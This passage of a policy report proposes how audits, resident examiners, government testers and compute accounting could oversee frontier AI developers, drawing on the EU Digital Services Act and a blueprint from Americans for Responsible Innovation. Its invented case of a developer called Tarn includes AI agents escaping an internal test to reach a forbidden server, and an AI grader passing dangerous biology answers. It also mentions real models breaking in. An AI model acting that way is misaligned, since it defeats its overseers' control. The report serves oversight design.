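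A cautious verifier should assume the highest utilisation the provider could have reached. Baker and colleagues say that training commonly reaches about 50 per cent. If the verifier assumes that figure, an honest provider whose chips reach only 40 per cent would have 0.78 × 10²⁶ operations unexplained, even if it declared every operation the chips performed. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such a provider run its chips more efficiently. Power meters could also show when chips were idle, so that the verifier does not count those hours as available.

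The declared runs need checking as well. If the large training run actually used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, the remainder at 40 per cent utilisation rises from 0.41 to 0.71 × 10²⁶. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes possible chips that would issue a receipt for each piece of work, so that a developer could prove its total without revealing its methods. For now, a verifier would have to rely on billing records, meters and the developer's own logs. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a developer allocates its computing power, and their highest assurance level would extend the checks to the chips.

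A provider can use the same formula to work out which customers it needs to watch. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes about 60,000 H100s at 34 per cent utilisation. If each chip's peak rate is taken as 10¹⁵ operations a second, about 38,000 would be enough at the same utilisation, so a provider that watched only customers with at least 60,000 could miss one that crossed the threshold.

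A regulator also has to add up the remainders across providers and quarters, because a single run can use several data centres or last longer than 90 days. The accounts have to arrive while there is still time to stop the run, which is the principle behind the IAEA's timeliness goals.

### Privacy, cost and chips that nobody counts

Records of how many chips a developer uses, and when, can reveal its plans to a rival. Heim and colleagues would monitor only the largest customers, without inspecting their code or data, and would set clear terms on who sees the records. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors read the meters on site, and that the data centre's owner be allowed to take apart a random sample of them to check that they have no other function. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports a similar concern from China's internet regulator,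 which has questioned Nvidia over whether location software could give the United States secret access to Chinese systems. Nvidia denies this.

The cost of measuring electricity use varies widely. A few ordinary meters can measure a whole data centre, but their readings include the cooling and other equipment, which makes the estimate of operations less certain. Measuring each chip separately is more precise but could require redesigning thousands of servers. Inspectors are also scarce. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for BIS in the 2027 financial year, and Avellar doubts that this would be enough. Private auditors could do some of the work, but the government has no system for accrediting them.

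The hardest limit on verification is undeclared computing power. Governments may not be able to find many of the older chips, and C4ADS (2026) found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China in September. In the example above, another 20,000 chips outside the system could perform 0.62 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation. Together with the remaining 0.41 × 10²⁶, that is just enough for an undeclared run of 10²⁶ operations.

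Better training methods make this harder because they let developers build an equally capable model with fewer operations. If 10²⁵ operations became enough to train a dangerous model, the provider in the example could no longer rule one out. Each percentage point of utilisation represents 0.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so even if every other figure were exact, the verifier would have to know the chips' utilisation to within about one point.

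## How audit and inspection can be combined, and what that would take

Records of computing power use might reveal an undeclared training run, but they can't show whether a developer tested its model for help with biological weapons, or whether anyone at the company can stop a launch. An auditor who visits once a year can check both but would usually arrive too late to stop an attack by AI agents. An examiner based at the company might be there in time but might lack the skills to test a model. Several proposals, and one European law already in force, therefore combine the methods.

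### Matching each check to the rate of change

Brundage and colleagues propose dividing the work by how fast each subject changes. Auditors would examine a company's management, safety culture and general security once or twice a year. Each training run, release or serious incident would trigger its own review. Software would monitor things that can change on any day, such as the filters on a live service, logging every change and raising an alert when the system moved outside agreed limits.

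Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, similarly judge that findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering new ways round its safeguards. Findings about access controls and logging last longer, and findings about who makes decisions last longest. This order seems right, though nobody has measured how quickly each kind of finding goes out of date.

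Applied to a frontier developer, the division might look like this.

| Subject | When to check | Who could check | What would end the finding's validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to block a launch; size of the safety team | Once a year | Private auditor | A reorganisation, or a new head of safety |
| Protection of model weights | Twice a year, with automatic scans in between | Private security firm | A new data centre, or a break-in |
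| A model's dangerous abilities | Before wide internal use and before release | Government testers | More training, or new tools |
| Filters and monitoring on live systems | Continuously, by software | Resident examiners, who read the alerts | A test score outside the agreed range |
| Use of computing power | Every month | Regulator, with the compute provider's records | Newly installed chips |

The last column reflects another idea from Brundage and colleagues, a certificate that lapses. It would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, its safety settings and how customers access it. If the developer materially changed any of these, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed the change. Similarly, an aviation company that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements has to apply to amend its approval.

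AI developers make far more changes than airlines do, and it is hard to say which are material. Suppose a developer changes a model or the software around it 200 times a year, and an auditor needs three days to review each change. Reviewing them all would take 600 days of work, or nearly three full-time people for a single model. Reviewing only the ten largest would take 30 days, but a small adjustment to a filter could matter more than any of the ten.

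A short automatic test after every change would help. Suppose a model normally refuses 95 per cent of a set of 500 dangerous requests. Chance alone typically moves the score by about one percentage point from one such set to another, so the auditor could ignore a fall of one point and suspend the certificate after a fall of five. The developer shouldn't see the requests in advance.

### Sharing the work with a regulator

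A regulator can repeat a sample of private auditors' checks, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Suppose an auditor makes 50 checks on a developer and is too lenient in 10 of them. If the regulator repeats 10 of the 50 at random, it has about a 92 per cent chance of including at least one lenient check. If the auditor was lenient only once, the chance is 20 per cent. Repeat checks are therefore much more likely to expose an auditor who is often lenient than to catch a single bad decision. They also don't cover subjects the auditor never examined, so the regulator would have to examine some of those itself.

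In Britain, if the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is worried about a company, it can order a review by an outside expert, known as a skilled person, and make the company pay. The FCA always decides what the review covers. According to the FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26*, it ordered 31 reviews that year, most often about financial crime, and 11 firms carried them out. The 19 reviews that finished during the year cost an average of £2.5 million. Three reviews of insurance businesses cost much less, about £625,000 in total, according to the FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026).

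This method would suit AI well. A regulator can't employ a specialist in every kind of computer security, but it could hire one for six weeks when it has a reason to. The company can't limit the review to subjects where it expects to do well. Britain has already extended the method to online platforms. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can use such reports to investigate a possible breach or understand a risk, as *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains.

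These reviews have two drawbacks. The regulator orders one only when it is already worried, so somebody else must notice the first sign of trouble. The company also usually picks the expert. It did so in 26 of the 31 cases, and the FCA's *Skilled person reviews* shows that it did so in all eight cases between April and June 2026. The FCA has to approve the choice, which rules out obviously unsuitable firms, but an expert who hopes for more of this work still has a reason to be known among companies as reasonable.

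Resident examiners can also call in specialist testers who know how to attack a model, much as New York's bank teams drew on experts in particular risks. The residents can tell the testers what the company has changed recently and which engineer to ask about it. Testers who visit every developer can also tell when one company's results look odd. This arrangement depends on residents recognising when they need help, which the inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant failed to do. Some visits should therefore happen automatically, such as before each major release.

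### Europe's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the best working example of a law that combines audit with inspection. It covers the largest online platforms and search engines, including Facebook, TikTok and the shopping sites Temu and AliExpress. Each company must assess the risks its service creates, reduce them, and commission an independent audit at least once a year. The European Commission can demand information, inspect a company's premises and order access to its algorithms. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover (EU Law Analysis, 2025).

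The risks are different from those of frontier AI, but the legal problem is similar. A company writes its own risk assessment, and someone else has to decide whether it is good enough.

The audits do find faults. In the second round, published in late 2025, 19 platforms received a negative overall opinion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026). A platform can comply with most of the law and still receive a negative overall opinion. KPMG, which is one of the auditors, found in its *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) that only 6 per cent of auditors' opinions on particular obligations were negative, down from 11 per cent a year earlier. The fall could reflect better behaviour by the platforms or more lenient auditing.

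Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, gives reasons to suspect that the audits were lenient from the start. When EY audited Facebook, its standard was mostly copied from the text of the law, with the company's own definitions of unclear words added. EY had agreed in its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, not to give opinions on what the law meant. The auditors also did little testing, and several declined to give any assurance about how the platforms' algorithms worked. The reports did make some useful facts public, such as that Facebook considers 72 hours a "timely" response to certain complaints.

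The worst gap appeared where audit and inspection overlapped, because most auditors refused to give an opinion on a company's compliance with any obligation the Commission was already investigating. They argued that the Commission might have evidence they hadn't seen. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, thinks they also feared being sued if the Commission later disagreed with them. EY's first audit of Facebook left out 14 provisions of the law, including the main duties to assess and reduce risk.

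AliExpress's first auditor, which the company paid, also gave no opinion on those duties. After a publicly funded investigation, the Commission fined AliExpress in July 2026 for breaching them, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). Jahangir's *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (2026) reported that the fine was the largest so far under the law and that AliExpress called it disproportionate.

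One auditor, FTI Consulting, behaved differently when it audited the social network X. It criticised X's risk assessment even though the Commission was investigating it. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, saying that the Commission might reach a different view. X then hired another firm, BDO, which gave no opinion on anything under investigation. Albert points out that the law allowed X to do this. A legislature writing a similar law for AI could prevent it by requiring auditors to give an opinion, even a provisional one, on every obligation, and by letting the regulator choose the auditor.

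The Commission's own work has had more effect, but it is slow. It first asked Temu for information in June 2024 and fined it €200 million in May 2026, 23 months later. Temu then had three months to propose a fix, and officials had two more to approve the plan. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major AI model releases at about 110 days, so about six major models could have been released between the first request and the fine.

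Temu had based its risk assessment on general information about online shopping, not on tests of its own site. The European Commission hired an independent testing organisation to buy products there, and a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, according to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). An AI regulator could respond to a vague safety framework the same way, by paying someone to test the model. The Commission's list of its main evidence against Temu didn't include a yearly audit. The Commission relied on similar evidence against AliExpress, including the company's risk assessments and its answers to formal questions, according to CDE Almería's *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros*.

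Companies sometimes change before they are fined. After the Commission provisionally found Meta in breach, the company agreed to let users report illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. Other cases take years. *Meta faces fines as EU accuses it of failing to protect Facebook* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the Commission accused Meta of failing to assess the risk of scam advertisements, in an investigation that began in April 2024.

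The DSA also lets the Commission make a company's commitments legally binding. In 2025 the Commission did this with AliExpress's offer to change how it handles complaints and advertising, among other things. AliExpress now reports on these commitments to an independent monitoring trustee, who reports to the Commission every year, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*. Frontier developers have already published long lists of commitments, and a regulator could make some of them binding in the same way without first writing its own standard.

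### The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation

The DSA started with private auditors and kept the regulator as a backup. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would reverse that order. Under its August 2026 blueprint, the government would carry out every examination at first, because there is no healthy market of private AI auditors.

Private firms would join only after officials certified that enough firms were competent to examine a given risk, such as cyberattacks. Each developer would then have to pass two examinations for that risk, one by the government and one by an accredited firm of the developer's choice. Later, private firms would usually do both examinations, and the government would assign one of the two firms. Officials would still do some of the examinations themselves to stay able to judge the firms' work.

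Any marked difference between two examinations would prompt a review, and a firm that acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation. Developers would pay through a fund run by the regulator, much like the central fund in Gujarat. Private firms could have some protection from lawsuits while officials examined the same risks, but would lose it once the public depended mainly on the firms. These measures deal well with lenient auditors, but they involve a lot of repetition, since five areas of risk with two examiners each means ten examinations per cycle.

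ARI also published a story about a fictional developer, Unicorn AI, to show how the plan might work. In the story, a team of 10 to 12 federal examiners works at the company permanently. Unicorn tells them 45 days before it plans to use a new model internally, and a separate team of government testers then has 30 days to examine it. They test a version without its safeguards, in an isolated environment that the company can't watch. They find that the model is better at hacking than Unicorn's own tests had shown, and good enough to cross a danger threshold in Unicorn's framework. The lead examiner sends a letter, Unicorn has seven days to reply with a plan, and it stops using the model internally until it has fixed the problem.

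This would be harder in practice than in the story, where Unicorn's framework contains a clear threshold and the company obeys it. Many real frameworks are vaguer, and a real company might argue about the test for months. Under ARI's blueprint, if the developer and the examiners dispute whether a safeguard is good enough, the developer should stop until they settle it. That rule is safe, but it would give examiners great power over a company competing with other developers. Even without a dispute, 45 days is about two-fifths of the usual time between major models.

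A permanent team is better used to check Unicorn's quarterly reports. The company has to state what share of its computing power goes to research that AI does by itself, and what share of the AI's output a person reviews. The resident examiners estimate the same figures themselves, which gives the regulator something to compare the reports with. If the company reports that people review 30 per cent of the output and the examiners think it is 10 per cent, someone has to explain the gap.

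### The developer's own auditors

Banks and listed companies usually have an internal audit team that checks the company's controls. The team reports to the board so that managers can't suppress its findings. The EU's code of practice for AI models already asks developers to make someone responsible for giving the board this kind of assurance. The second layer of the White House Accord is a similar team.

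Internal auditors can see more than any outsider, with less risk of a leak. They work at the company all year and can examine a new problem in six to eight weeks without negotiating a contract. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists when needed. The British bank Monzo instead began by hiring an outside firm for all its internal audits and gradually built its own team, an approach that may be more realistic for a young company.

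Internal auditors are employees of the developer, so outsiders have good reason not to take their word alone. Internal auditors' work is most useful to other overseers as evidence. A private auditor can repeat some of their checks and, if the results match, rely on the rest. A regulator can read their past reports and see whether the board acted on them. But internal auditors may write less frankly if they know that a regulator will read every draft, so it may be better to give the regulator only finished reports.

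Internal audit can also be reduced to reading policies. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, an American credit agency that hackers broke into in 2017. It had risk registers and procedures for handling incidents, but it had not fixed a known weakness in its software.

### One year at an imaginary developer

Suppose a developer called Tarn is subject to a law that combines these ideas. A public regulator keeps 12 examiners at the company and can demand any record, order a skilled-person review and fine Tarn for missing a deadline. Government testers must examine each major model before Tarn's staff use it widely. The regulator also has the 72-hour emergency power that ARI proposes, and it appoints a private auditor for three years. No country has such a law, and the events below are invented.

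In January, the private auditor examines Tarn's governance. It picks three of last year's launches at random and follows each through emails, logs and interviews. On paper, the head of safety can block any launch, but for one of the three she received the test results only two hours before the decision. The auditor can't order Tarn to do anything, so it sends its report to the board and the regulator on the same day. The regulator requires Tarn to give her the results at least five working days before a decision, and can fine Tarn if it doesn't. The rest of the finding stays valid for a year unless Tarn reorganises its management.

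In April, at the first release, government testers find that Tarn's new model falls below every danger threshold in the company's framework. They issue a certificate that lists the version, filters and tools they tested. The resident examiners compare the logs and confirm that customers are using the same version. In May, Tarn connects the model to a web browser, so the certificate no longer covers hacking. The regulator tells Tarn to switch the browser off until the testers finish a new check, which takes nine days.

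In July, an automatic alert shows that AI agents in an internal test have reached a server they shouldn't be able to reach. Tarn's engineers block the route and want to restart the test the next morning. A resident examiner who has seen the same alert asks how the agents got out, but nobody knows. She asks Tarn to wait, and a manager refuses because the test is delaying the next model.

The regulator orders a 72-hour halt to that kind of test and leaves the rest of the company alone. Using the logs and the engineers' answers, it persuades a judge to extend the order for three weeks. It also orders a skilled-person review by a security firm, at Tarn's expense. Meanwhile Tarn's internal auditors search for the same weakness elsewhere and find it in two other tests. The security firm discovers that all three tests share a password. Tarn changes the system, the firm checks the repair, and the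 tests restart.

In October, Tarn prepares its second release. Its own safety tests take 9 days, down from 20 in the spring. The examiners ask why, and Tarn explains that an AI system now marks the answers. This is a reasonable way to save time, but the government testers mark a random tenth of the answers by hand and find that the AI system has been passing some dangerous answers about biology. The regulator extends the testing period, which the law allows for a good reason, so Tarn can't release the model yet. Tarn corrects the marking and runs the tests again. The model still falls below the threshold, and it launches eight days late.

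The yearly auditor would have found the late test results alone. But a yearly audit wouldn't have stopped the July test from restarting, and resident examiners alone might not have noticed the bad marking in October. In each case, only the regulator could force a change, and it relied on evidence that someone else had gathered or explained.

### Staff and cost

Here is a rough estimate of what this system would need each year for five developers. Most of the figures are deliberately generous assumptions. The team size comes from ARI's story and is close to the New York average in 2014. The audit price is Brundage and colleagues' figure for their second assurance level. The price of a skilled-person review is the FCA's average, converted at an assumed $1.35 to the pound.

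| | People | Cost | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident examiners | 60 | $24 million | 12 per developer, at $400,000 each including overheads |
| Government testers | 40 | $16 million | 8 for each of ARI's five areas of risk, shared by all developers |
| Regulator's central staff | 30 | $12 million | Lawyers, engineers and people who write standards |
| Private audits | 30 | $15 million | 3 per developer, at $1 million each |
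| Skilled-person reviews | 14 | $7 million | 2 a year across the industry |
| Internal auditors | 75 | $38 million | 15 per developer, at $500,000 each |
| Computing power for tests | – | $20 million | $4 million per developer |
| Total | About 250 | About $130 million | |

That is about $26 million per developer, or 0.13 per cent of a company's annual revenue if that revenue is $20 billion. The regulator's staff would cost $52 million, roughly half the amount the House draft of June 2026 would have authorised for its licensing office. Money would not be the main obstacle even if the true cost were three times as high.

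Finding the people would be much harder. Perhaps 100 of the 250 would need to understand frontier models well, assuming that includes all the government testers, a third of the resident examiners and internal auditors, and half of the private reviewers. For comparison, METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo planned to send six to OpenAI. If the 100 specialists stayed four years on average, the system would need about 25 new ones every year, and rules against moving between developers and overseers would exclude many obvious candidates.

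Nobody seems to know how many people are suited to auditing or inspecting AI developers. Brundage and colleagues want companies, insurers and donors to pay for regular estimates of how much auditing the field can do. They also suggest training academics, including graduate students, many of whom have the technical skills and would welcome the income. Their proposed accreditation system would let people without full qualifications do limited technical tasks while they learned the other skills they need. ARI would put the government testers in a national laboratory that can hire faster and pay more than an ordinary agency.

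Private firms would also struggle to show that they are independent. Other industries commonly treat it as a warning sign when one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees. A firm that worked only for five developers would get at least 20 per cent of its fees from one of them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors should also take work outside frontier AI.

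A government that couldn't fill all these posts could begin with the testers and the power to order reviews, because a few people can then serve every developer. The resident teams need the most public staff, and they could start with four or five people each. Starting small would increase the chance of missing something like the alert in July.

### How combinations fail

Several overseers can exhaust the people they check. If six separate reviews in a year each take 15 days from each of ten members of a safety team, the team spends 900 person-days, or about four full-time jobs, answering questions. Gomez and colleagues warn that the time of both company staff and auditors limits how often a company can be audited.

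Much of this repetition is unnecessary. A developer could file its logs and test results once, in a place where all its overseers can search them, and one overseer could share interview notes with the rest. But some repetition is useful, as when New York's bank supervisors ask several people the same question. If every overseer works from the same file, a mistake in it will mislead them all.

A worse failure occurs when each overseer assumes that another has checked. Suppose one overseer working alone has a 60 per cent chance of catching a problem. If two work just as hard and independently of each other, the chance that at least one catches it is 84 per cent. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and their individual chances fall to 35 per cent, the combined chance is 58 per cent, slightly lower than with one overseer working alone.

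The European auditors who left subjects to the Commission show that this can happen even in public, with everyone's agreement. Brundage and colleagues expect a similar problem when several firms share one audit, so they want a lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit. A regulator could do the same for the whole system by keeping a list of every commitment the developer has made. The list would record who must check each commitment, when they last did so and what they examined, with a blank where nobody had checked.

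Findings can also fail to reach anyone who can act on them, as happened with the agents' message board at OpenAI. Adding overseers creates more places where a warning can be held up. An embedded evaluator's contract may bar it from telling the regulator what it has seen, an internal auditor may report to a board that meets only every three months, and an official may receive a report with the important paragraph redacted.

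Evaluators' contracts should always allow them to speak to the regulator, and auditors should send serious findings to the company and the regulator at the same time. Each finding also needs a deadline and a named person with the power to fix the problem. If the problem isn't fixed by the deadline, the matter should go automatically to someone more senior, and then to the regulator.

Some findings at one company matter most to another. OpenAI's disclosure, for example, led Anthropic to look for break-ins by its own models. Testers who work with every developer could pass on such a warning much sooner, if confidentiality rules let them describe the weakness without naming the company. In ARI's story, the dispute at Unicorn leads to a new minimum standard for every developer's hacking tests, but that takes months, and developers then have 60 days to update their frameworks. If AI agents are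 already exploiting a weakness, the regulator would also need a way to alert the other developers the same day.
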